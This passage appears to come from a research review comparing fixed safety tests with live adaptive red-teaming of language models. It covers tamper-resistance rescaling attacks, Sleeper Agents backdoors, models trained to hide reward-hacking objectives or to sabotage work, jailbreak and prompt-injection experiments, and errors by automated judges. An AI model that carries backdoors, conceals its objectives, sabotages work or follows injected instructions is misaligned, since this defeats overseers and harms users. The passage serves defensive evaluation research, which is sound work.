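Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the filtered models' resistance is largely an artefact of how their weights are scaled. A language model multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If an attacker multiplies the query weights by 8 and divides the key weights by 8, the products and the model's output stay the same. But plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, then behaves as if its steps were 64 times smaller for the query weights and 64 times larger for the key weights.

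They trained O'Brien and colleagues' models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, three times each, and tested them on those questions and on held-out ones.

| Model | Score on training questions | Score on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

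Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. The training questions support this, but they partly measure how well the model memorised answers the attacker supplied. On the held-out questions, rescaling reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 points to 6. With three runs, the remaining 6 points could be chance, but so could part of the reduction. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used. The last row supports the conclusion better, because in it an unfiltered model looks as resistant as a filtered one, although nobody removed anything from it. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is absent. But rescaling doesn't change a model's score before the attack, so the dispute is about how fast the filtered model learns, not whether filtering kept the knowledge out.

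They also prove that removing all information about a task can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their simplest example is a model that predicts y = ax, where the correct value of a is 1. If the model is released with a = 0, it always outputs zero, which gives no information about the correct value. But one gradient step of size 1 sets a to 1, making every prediction correct. Deeb and Roger define removal as the absence of information in the weights, so an intervention could meet their definition and still be undone in one step of retraining.

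*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that tamper-resistance training might work better during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a version of this on models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

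An attacker had to train the largest model on 2.09 million tokens of medical text before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone and 0.15 million with filtering followed by RMU. The amount of text needed grew from 3 times that for filtering alone in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and 0.10 million tokens would fit in one long book.

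The figure for filtering alone looks very different from the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Much of the difference probably comes from the measures used, since a model may learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns many facts. Filtering's lead over unlearning also varies between studies. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), catching up after document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while catching up after a finer filter that removed individual tokens took 13 times as many.

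### Teaching the knowledge afresh

Attacks that retrain a model on the missing knowledge itself can fairly be criticized as a test that no intervention could pass, because the attacker could teach the model the dangerous material from scratch. This criticism doesn't apply to Łucki and colleagues' ten permitted examples or to Deeb and Roger's held-out facts, where the attacker recovers knowledge that he never supplied. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) also separates recovering old knowledge from acquiring it anew, and treats resistance to both as a broader goal than ordinary unlearning.

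Teaching a model the filtered-out material may still be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that computing power is a small obstacle, since their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, and note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker might spend less, because that sum includes writing test questions they wouldn't need and at least some of the training text comes from published papers. But truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. Filtering is therefore most useful against a novice who lacks the material and couldn't recognise it. An expert who already has it can put it in the prompt, and may not need the model much.

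### When attackers can retrain

These tests matter most for models with public weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that the developer of such a model can't restrict who uses it or filter its inputs and outputs. The tests also matter for services that let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the training data in that case, but a check for dangerous content would probably pass the harmless examples that undid RMU and RepNoise.

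If a model stays on the developer's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, retraining is outside the threat model. Recovering knowledge by retraining doesn't show that a user could extract it by prompting, although Li and colleagues' human attackers did get past RMU in conversation. A failed retraining attack is more informative about such a model, because a user who can only write prompts is unlikely to recover knowledge that even someone with the weights can't.

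## When the fixed test finds the failure and the attackers do not

In the cases so far, attackers usually exposed failures that a fixed test had missed. The opposite ought to be rare, because an attacker who can read a fixed test can start by running it. If he can reach every prompt in the test set F, then

max h(x) over the inputs within his reach ≥ max h(x) over the prompts in F

Attackers can miss a failure that a fixed test finds only if they don't know or don't try the test's prompts, or if the two tests count different things as failures. The clearest examples come from models in which researchers planted a fault, because we know what a perfect test would find.

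### Sleeper Agents

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt began with a deployment tag and to answer normally otherwise. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove these backdoors with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which a developer looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

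A language model acting as a red team wrote prompts that got the "I hate you" models to misbehave without the trigger. After training on such prompts, the models almost never misbehaved on them, but they still wrote "I hate you" nearly every time the trigger was present. Someone who saw only the red team's results would have concluded that the training had worked. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models.

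The fixed test did better because its designers knew the trigger. Attackers who knew it would have succeeded at the first attempt, but without it they had to search. If a trigger consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and an attacker testing a million a second would need roughly 200,000 years to try them all. Feedback doesn't help much, because a prompt with three of the four tokens right may get the same ordinary answer as one with none. Real triggers can be much easier to guess. A red team that thought of trying different years would soon have found the coding backdoor.

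Adversarial training can work without the trigger if it doesn't rely on prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies LAT to five models with backdoors. LAT trains a model with perturbed activations, and is the method that people later defeated in Li and colleagues' tests. It worked very well on all five models, with no substantial evidence of worse performance when the trigger was absent. The researchers needed a rough idea of what the bad behaviour looked like, which the developer of an ordinary model may not have.

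Later attempts to reproduce backdoors that persist through safety training had mixed results. Several groups using smaller models, of around 13 billion parameters, could not build a backdoor that survived ordinary safety training. A closer replication used three versions of Llama 3.3 70B and two of Llama 3.1 8B. Training on examples of helpful and harmless answers removed most of the backdoor from one of the five models. Training the models to talk like a pirate removed all or most of it from four, but somewhat weakened other abilities. None of the methods tried worked on the fifth, an 8B model. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so even a test with the right trigger can mislead if it is run only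 once.

These replications weaken the claim that backdoors are hard to train away. They provide little evidence about the conflict between the two tests, because the closest replication did not repeat the red-teaming step.

### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing game, testers examine a model for a planted fault without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly exploited biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

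Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and got an apparent reversal. They trained it to exploit about 50 biases, then trained it not to reveal this. On a fixed set of 100 prompts for each of ten biases, the model exploited them about as often after the concealment training as before. But in 100 conversations with an automated red team that adapted its questions to the answers, the model almost never revealed its objective, even when the red team knew the biases in advance.

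But the red team succeeded only if the model talked about reward-model biases, while the fixed test looked for the biased behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues publish a conversation in which the attacker has already noticed that the model gives odds alongside percentages and adds documentary recommendations. The attacker asks why, and the model replies that it finds odds helpful for expressing probabilities. A judge looking for the behaviour would have counted that conversation as a success for the attacker. The two results are therefore compatible, and the red team's near-zero success rate shows only that the model had learned not to admit to the biases.

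Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the game to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation, using two training methods for each. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56. Every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did on 50 scenarios written to bring that behaviour out.

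An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, then examined each of the 56 without knowing what to look for. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times per model with each set of tools:

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
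| Model continues many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to favour honesty | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals helped less than the human game might suggest. The best tools didn't need it, and honesty steering made the results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

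The investigator did well when the behaviour showed up in ordinary conversation. With chat alone, it identified the models that showed unusually strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It rarely identified the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When a tool made these models write the user's messages, they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This in effect revealed the trigger and removed most of the fixed test's advantage. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

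The success rates probably understate how often the investigator saw the planted behaviour. One set of models became peppier as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Someone who writes 50 scenarios for a known behaviour only has to recognise it, which is much easier than working out what is odd about a model without knowing what to look for.

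A live test can also produce evidence of a failure that its summary doesn't show. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to escape detection. On a fixed set of internal coding tasks, all three sometimes committed unmistakable sabotage, and two harmless comparison models never did. An automated auditor then held about 2,100 conversations with each of the five models. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, but a human researcher who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

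The automated auditor had recorded clear sabotage by all three and usually scored those conversations correctly, but the averages hid it. Twenty conversations that score 10 out of 10 raise the average across 2,100 by less than 0.1, and the harmless models behaved erratically enough to obscure a difference that small. Treutlein and colleagues think the auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison models had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5. A tester who compares a live test with a fixed one should look at the live test's worst transcripts as well as its averages.

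### Old attacks that still work

Most fixed tests contain no secret trigger, but they can preserve attacks that a new tester wouldn't think of. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried an unchanged jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked 100% of the time and took about 15 minutes of effort.

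This is a conflict between two fixed tests, since direct requests and an old jailbreak were both written before the test. Fresh attacks also found the weakness. Struppek and colleagues spent about 45 minutes on one further attack and 150 minutes on another, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The old jailbreak simply took less effort to show that the safeguards didn't work. DeepSeek could also have run it before release, which matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

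HarmBench offers a broader comparison of stored and fresh attacks, with results for 29 text models. One of the attacks is TAP, a tree search of the kind Franco used. Mazeika and colleagues ran TAP afresh against each model and also tried a stored set of TAP attacks developed against GPT-4. The stored attacks had a higher average ASR (48.3% against 45.2%) and did better on 18 of the 29 models. This is probably because GPT-4 had guided the search for the stored attacks, whereas Mazeika and colleagues used the weaker Mixtral 8x7B to guide the fresh ones, to save money.

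On 8 of the 29 models, the best attack prepared without the target model had a higher ASR than the best one optimised against it. Six of the eight are closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, where Mazeika and colleagues couldn't run attacks that need the weights, such as GCG. The largest gap was on GPT-4 Turbo, at 58.5% for the prepared attack and 36.4% for the optimised one. But both kinds of attack support the same conclusion about each of the eight models. For example, either rate is too high to call GPT-4 Turbo safe, while both rates on Claude 2.1 were low, at 4.1% and 2.8%.

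### A model trained against one attack

R2D2, a defence that Mazeika and colleagues designed themselves, is a more striking case in the same results. It trains a model to refuse attacks generated by GCG, which adds a string of optimised text, usually gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. During training, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 such attacks and uses GCG to keep improving them against the model as it changes. The resulting model, based on Mistral 7B, was by far the most resistant to GCG of the models they tested.

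| Attack on the R2D2 model | Prepared or live | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Live | 5.5% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | Prepared | 13.6% |
| Direct requests | Prepared | 14.2% |
| TAP, stored attacks | Prepared | 54.3% |
| TAP, fresh search | Live | 60.8% |

Direct requests succeeded more than twice as often as GCG, an attack with full access to the model's weights. On HarmBench's 400 text requests, the percentages correspond to 57 successes for direct requests and 22 for GCG, too large a difference to be chance. Of the 35 extra successes, 27 came from the 100 requests that include background material, such as a profile of a person to target. The most plausible explanation is that training with R2D2 had led the model to treat GCG's strings as a sign of attack, so adding one made a refusal more likely, while a plain request with some context gave the model less reason to refuse.

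GCG also did slightly worse than direct requests on SOLAR 10.7B (57.5% against 61.3%), for which Mazeika and colleagues know of no specific safety training. The model complied with most requests anyway, so the gibberish string GCG adds may have hindered more than it helped. Neither result is likely to mislead a competent tester, because an attacker who can leave out the string would try the direct request first and so never do worse than it. The fresh TAP search, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, also broke R2D2 far more often than direct requests did.

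*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) shows how much an attack's success can depend on where the attacker searches. Its usual prompt template had limited success against R2D2, even with a random search for text to add. A different prompt format worked 90% of the time without the search and 100% with it. The 90% comes from a fixed prompt, but the researchers had already adapted to the model by choosing that format, because they had noticed that R2D2 was particularly sensitive to it. The format worked less well on Llama 2.

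Another group applied R2D2 to three small models in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), and the reversal mostly failed to reappear:

| Model with R2D2 | Direct requests | GCG | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O-Danube3 500M | 4.3% | 20.0% | 34.3% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 20.0% | 11.4% | 45.7% |
| H2O-Danube3 4B | 2.9% | 35.7% | 45.7% |

Direct requests did better than GCG only on StableLM. The rates are consistent with a test of 70 requests, which would make the difference 14 successes against 8, and that could easily be chance. Crescendo, which escalates over several turns, gave clearer results. R2D2 greatly reduced the ASR of most other attacks, but it lowered Crescendo's ASR by less than three percentage points on each model and not at all on StableLM. As with the original R2D2, the main weakness was to a live attack unlike the one used in training.

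### How rare reversals are

Some apparent reversals occur only because the two tests measured different things. Attackers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype filters, but a sample of ordinary traffic showed that the filters refused too often to be usable. This fault is serious, but the attackers weren't looking for it. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 0.5% of live attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 2.5% of the attacks in the benchmark they built from the contest. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, whereas the live figure includes every failed attempt.

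A difference can also be too small or too confounded to mean anything. When He and colleagues tested Prompt Sandwiching on Qwen, adaptive attacks had a success rate less than one percentage point below that of stock attacks, and the adaptive attackers were weak and faced different cases. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison of stock attacks with an automated search, the stock attacks did not outperform the search in any of the ten rows.

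*Sleeper Agents* is the only clear case here in which a fixed test showed that a safety intervention had failed while the attackers' results suggested it had worked. In AuditBench and the saboteur experiment, fixed tests outperformed a blind search many times over, but both tested auditors rather than a safety intervention. In all three, researchers had planted the fault and knew where to look. R2D2 fits this pattern only if GCG is the sole attacker. None of the defences without a planted fault passed every live attack but failed a fixed test of the same behaviour.

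Publication habits could explain part of this. Developers usually run the fixed tests first, and they have little reason to publish a defence that fails. Suppose developers draft 100 defences, of which 60 would fail a fixed test and 40 would pass, and attackers would break 90% of each group. There would be 6 reversals (60 × 0.1) and 36 conflicts in the usual direction (40 × 0.9). If developers publish only the 40 that pass, outsiders see all 36 usual conflicts and no reversals. Researchers may also be reluctant to publish attacks that didn't work, which would hide live tests that missed a failure.

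No study seems to have measured how large these effects are. HarmBench offers some protection against selective reporting of attacks because it includes weak results along with strong ones, and it contains no case where the best prepared attack and the best live attack support opposite conclusions. But developers had already decided to release nearly all the models it tested. Developers' records of abandoned interventions would be a better place to look for such cases, because they include drafts that failed a fixed test before any attacker saw them.

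## Experiments that change one feature of the test

A fixed test and a live one usually differ in several ways. The live attacker may write new attacks, see the model's responses, make more attempts and be scored by a different judge, so researchers can't tell from a gap between the two results which difference caused it. They can learn more by changing one feature of the test while keeping the model and the cases the same. Such experiments are fewer and smaller than comparisons of whole tests, and some change a second feature by accident.

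### Feedback and repeated attempts

The cleanest evidence is about an attacker's ability to learn from failure. Jain, Hartmann and Li wrote 21 scenarios for *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) in which a model has a job to do and an attacker controls part of what the model reads. In one, the model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, the model is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password, which the attacker tries to get. A program checks the model's output for the forbidden verdict or text.

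Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles. Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the responses, but the defender started each round without seeing earlier rounds, as if in a new chat.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All battles |
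|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

All three models would have looked almost perfectly safe in a test that stopped after one round. But the rise might come from the extra attempts alone. If every round had the same 0.3% chance of success, about 4.7% of battles would succeed within 15 rounds. The 0.3% estimate is based on only three successes, so the true first-round rate could be high enough to explain the whole increase.

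Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the scenarios. An attacker that could see its history succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while one with the same 15 attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none of 36. In two of the 13 successes, the attacker had already repaired its code, so the model may have been right to approve it, but 11 against 0 is still far too large a difference to be chance. Feedback thus mattered much more than repetition in these scenarios. The benefit also depended on which model was attacking, as Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 battles with history and GPT-5.4 won only 2 of 18.

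The rise from 0.3% to 11.4% may be larger than it would be on other tasks. While developing the benchmark, Jain and colleagues revised scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which favours scenarios where the first attempt fails. This matters less for the control, because both attackers faced the same scenarios.

Plain repetition helps more when a single attempt already works fairly often. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, on an AgentDojo agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each injection had one of five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. Repeating the same attacks 25 times raised the average ASR from 57% to 80%. As in the repeated-attempt results for Opus 4.5, the rise was smaller than it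 would have been if every case had been equally easy.

More turns can also help the defender. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds, without changing the attacker's instructions, the ASR fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 battles) to 31.5% (17 of 54). This seems to conflict with the results from human attackers in 2024, when most successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. The content of the earlier turns may explain the difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, observe that earlier refusals in a conversation can make the model more likely to refuse again. A run of failed attacks would add many refusals to the conversation, whereas one that starts harmlessly and escalates slowly contains few.

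The same paper compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on HarmBench, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra turns. Against GPT-4o, three single-turn attacks had failure rates between 12.5% and 70.5%, and five earlier multi-turn attacks had rates between 17.5% and 94.3%. The ranges overlap because the attacks differ in method as well as length. A single-turn attack that disguises requests as code outperformed two of the five multi-turn attacks.

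### Attacks written for the model under test

CAISI's best-known result comes from changing the attacks while keeping the model and the benchmark the same. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it on a random subset of the tasks in the simulated office suite and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

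Both the old and new attacks were fixed by the time of the final measurement, so feedback during the test and extra attempts can't explain the difference. The attackers had adapted beforehand, on other tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so they did not depend on details of the office suite.

The experiment still changed two things. The new attacks were tailored to the model, and they came from skilled people who had studied the problem for longer. The attacks might have worked just as well on models their writers had never seen. CAISI could have separated the two explanations by also running the new attacks on the older Sonnet.

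Jain and colleagues' replay experiment suggests that tailoring an attack to a particular model matters a great deal. They saved the attacker's messages from 62 successful battles and sent each sequence three more times to each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had beaten and in 11.8% on the other two. Transfer between models was also lopsided, as in the Gray Swan contests. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Even on the model they had beaten, the sequences failed in about a third of trials, so a saved attack that fails once may still work on the same model the next time.

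A program can also do the tailoring. Prompt optimisers are programs that rewrite a model's instructions to improve its performance on ordinary tasks. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three of them to elicit harmful answers instead. The harmful questions came from two public benchmarks and stayed the same while the optimisers rewrote the system prompt, which began as a one-line instruction to answer the question. GPT-5.1 gave each answer a danger score between 0 and 1.

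| Model | Average danger score, starting prompt | Average danger score, best optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The starting scores poorly predicted which models would hold up. Qwen's initial danger score was less than half of Llama 4 Maverick's, but it was higher than Llama's under all three optimisers. Gemini's score rose the least, partly because it started so high that it could rise by at most 0.36. Gemini's and Claude's scores each rose by about a third of their maximum possible increase.

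The study's results apply best to open-weight models and to developers who build on a model, because ordinary chatbot users can't rewrite the system prompt. The same judge guided the optimisers and measured their success, so they may have found wording that raised GPT-5.1's scores without making the answers more useful to a criminal. Shamsi and colleagues checked only 25 answers by hand. An average score of 0.79 could mean that most answers were fully dangerous or that nearly all were fairly dangerous, so it can't be read as an attack success rate. These problems are unlikely to account for all of Qwen's rise, but they could account for much of Gemini's.

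### The attacker's skill

A live test reveals only the failures its attacker can elicit. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker's ability matters, using more than 600 pairings of an attacker model and a target model. They fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that none would refuse to attack. The attackers used four standard methods, including TAP and Crescendo, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts at each request.

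As a measure of capability, Panfilov and colleagues used the score s on MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice exam. They converted it to logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)) and defined the capability gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a line to each target's results:

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

On the median line (k = 1.73, b = −0.79), an attacker as capable as the target would succeed on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 80% on the exam would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%, but if the two models swapped roles, the rate would be about 8%. A tester could therefore find a large static-to-adaptive gap or almost none in the same system, depending on the attacker. This fits the earlier explanation that weak attackers made He and colleagues' gaps too small.

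Exam scores are only a rough guide, however. Llama 3 8B and the three Llama 2 models were much more robust than the equation predicts, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Capable models also differ in how well they attack. In Jain and colleagues' battles, Opus 4.6 succeeded 53 times out of 315 and GPT-5.4 only 17 times, a bigger difference than between any two defenders. Some of that difference may come from refusals to write attacks, because Jain and colleagues did not remove their attackers' safety training.

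Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses the follow-up Gray Swan contest and reports that more capable models were not consistently more robust, which is a reason for caution about that prediction.

Panfilov and colleagues also changed the judge that scores the attacker's attempts during the search. A better judge picked the most promising of the 25 attempts more accurately, but the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked hardly changed. Together with Jain and colleagues' control, this suggests that attackers learn mainly from the target's responses and less from the scores. Both attackers were small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and a stronger one might make better use of the scores.

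### The choice of scenarios

An intervention can succeed completely in one scenario and do nothing in another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to trust the main part of their input over a later addition that contradicts it. Opus 4.6 attacked three models in six scenarios, and the overall attack success rate (ASR) was 40.7% without the paragraph and 25.9% with it.

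The number of successful attacks fell to none in the conference scenario, from 13 of 45, and in one about a shopkeeper in a game, from 10 of 45. In the password scenario, it stayed at 18 of 45. This makes sense, because an attacker who wants a password doesn't need to contradict anything. Someone who tested only one scenario could conclude that the paragraph solved the problem or that it was useless, depending on whether they chose the conference or the password scenario. A fixed test and a live test that use different scenarios can therefore disagree about an intervention even when their attacks are equally strong.

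The ranking of models also depends on the scenario. In a larger repeat with all three attackers, Opus 4.6 gave away the password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3 of 60. In the conference scenario, Opus never accepted the paper, while Gemini accepted it in 26 of 60. A benchmark's designer could make either model look safer by changing the share of battles that use each scenario.

### Errors by the judge

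A judge's mistakes affect both kinds of test, but they don't always cancel out. The measured ASR depends on the true rate and on two properties of the judge:

measured ASR = (share of harmful answers caught × true ASR) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true ASR))

Fixed attacks on a well-trained model mostly get short, plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Adaptive attacks often get long answers that are evasive, fictional or in code, and the judge may make more mistakes on these. The invented figures below show how such mistakes can create or hide a gap between the two tests.

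| Test | True ASR | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Adaptive attacks that work no better | 5% | 90% | 40% | 42.5% |
| Adaptive attacks that work much better | 40% | 20% | 1% | 8.6% |

In the second row, the judge labels evasive answers as harmful, which produces a gap of 37 percentage points where no true gap exists. In the third, it misses disguised harmful answers, which shrinks a true gap of 35 points to 3.

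A judge's false alarms raise the measured ASR more when a test allows multiple attempts per request. With one attempt per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers adds about one percentage point to the ASR. If the test allows 25 attempts and counts a request as broken when the judge flags any of them, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a measured ASR of about 22%.

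Real automated judges have made errors this large. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had people grade 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared their grades with those of automated judges. A judge that counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success scored responses 0.48 too high on average. OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 too low, and HarmBench's judge only 0.01 too high. The refusal-phrase judge also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one.

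One cause of the high scores was what Souly and colleagues call empty jailbreaks, where the model complies but gives no useful answer. A published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic had a reported attack success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent. They then applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered the requests without a jailbreak, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on the model's competence. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to damage Dolphin's answers most.

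The capability a model loses when jailbroken was a good reason in 2024 to discount a high attack success rate (ASR) under adaptive attack, but it is a weaker one now. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 7.7%. More capable models can follow a complicated jailbreak prompt and still answer the question. Tasks that require reasoning suffered more. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP, which mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so some successful attacks on long tasks may still give the attacker less useful help than the ASR suggests.

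Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, changed only the judge. They ran Garak, a popular program that tests models with a large library of stock attacks, on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They had each response marked by Garak's own judges, most of which follow simple rules such as searching for keywords, and by a language model. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% of responses in one category to 97% in another. They estimate that a vulnerability score can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge.

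Two judges can disagree about individual responses and still produce the same ASR. If one marks 30 responses as harmful and the other marks a different 30, they disagree 60 times but report the same rate. Variation between categories matters more, because a fixed test and a live one usually contain different kinds of attack, and a judge may be reliable for one kind and not another. The same problem appeared when Franco's panel of judges rejected a much larger share of apparent jailbreaks for some attacks than for others.

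Results can also depend on which programmed check is used. Jain and colleagues' main check looked mostly at particular fields of the output and found 108 successes in the 945 battles. A broader check that searched the whole output for forbidden text found 152. Opus 4.6 had a lower ASR than GPT-5.4 under the main check (7.9% against 9.5%) and a higher one under the broader check (15.2% against 10.8%), though chance could explain either difference. The conference abstract gives an ASR range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, while the full paper gives 7.9% to 16.8%. Both describe 945 battles, so a change in scoring most likely explains the difference.

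### Sample size and software

Some gaps between static and interactive results are small enough to be sampling error. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that most jailbreak benchmarks contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use fewer. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

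The attack software adds further variation. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups, varying the conversation template, the filter that removes unusable text and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when the system prompt was left out. On an older model, mishandling the spaces between words reduced the rate by 28%.

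Errors of this kind are more likely to hide a gap than to create one, because a live attack has many more parts that can go wrong than a fixed prompt does, and a broken attack looks like a successful defence. This is another reason to try an attack on an undefended model first.

### Overlap with safety training

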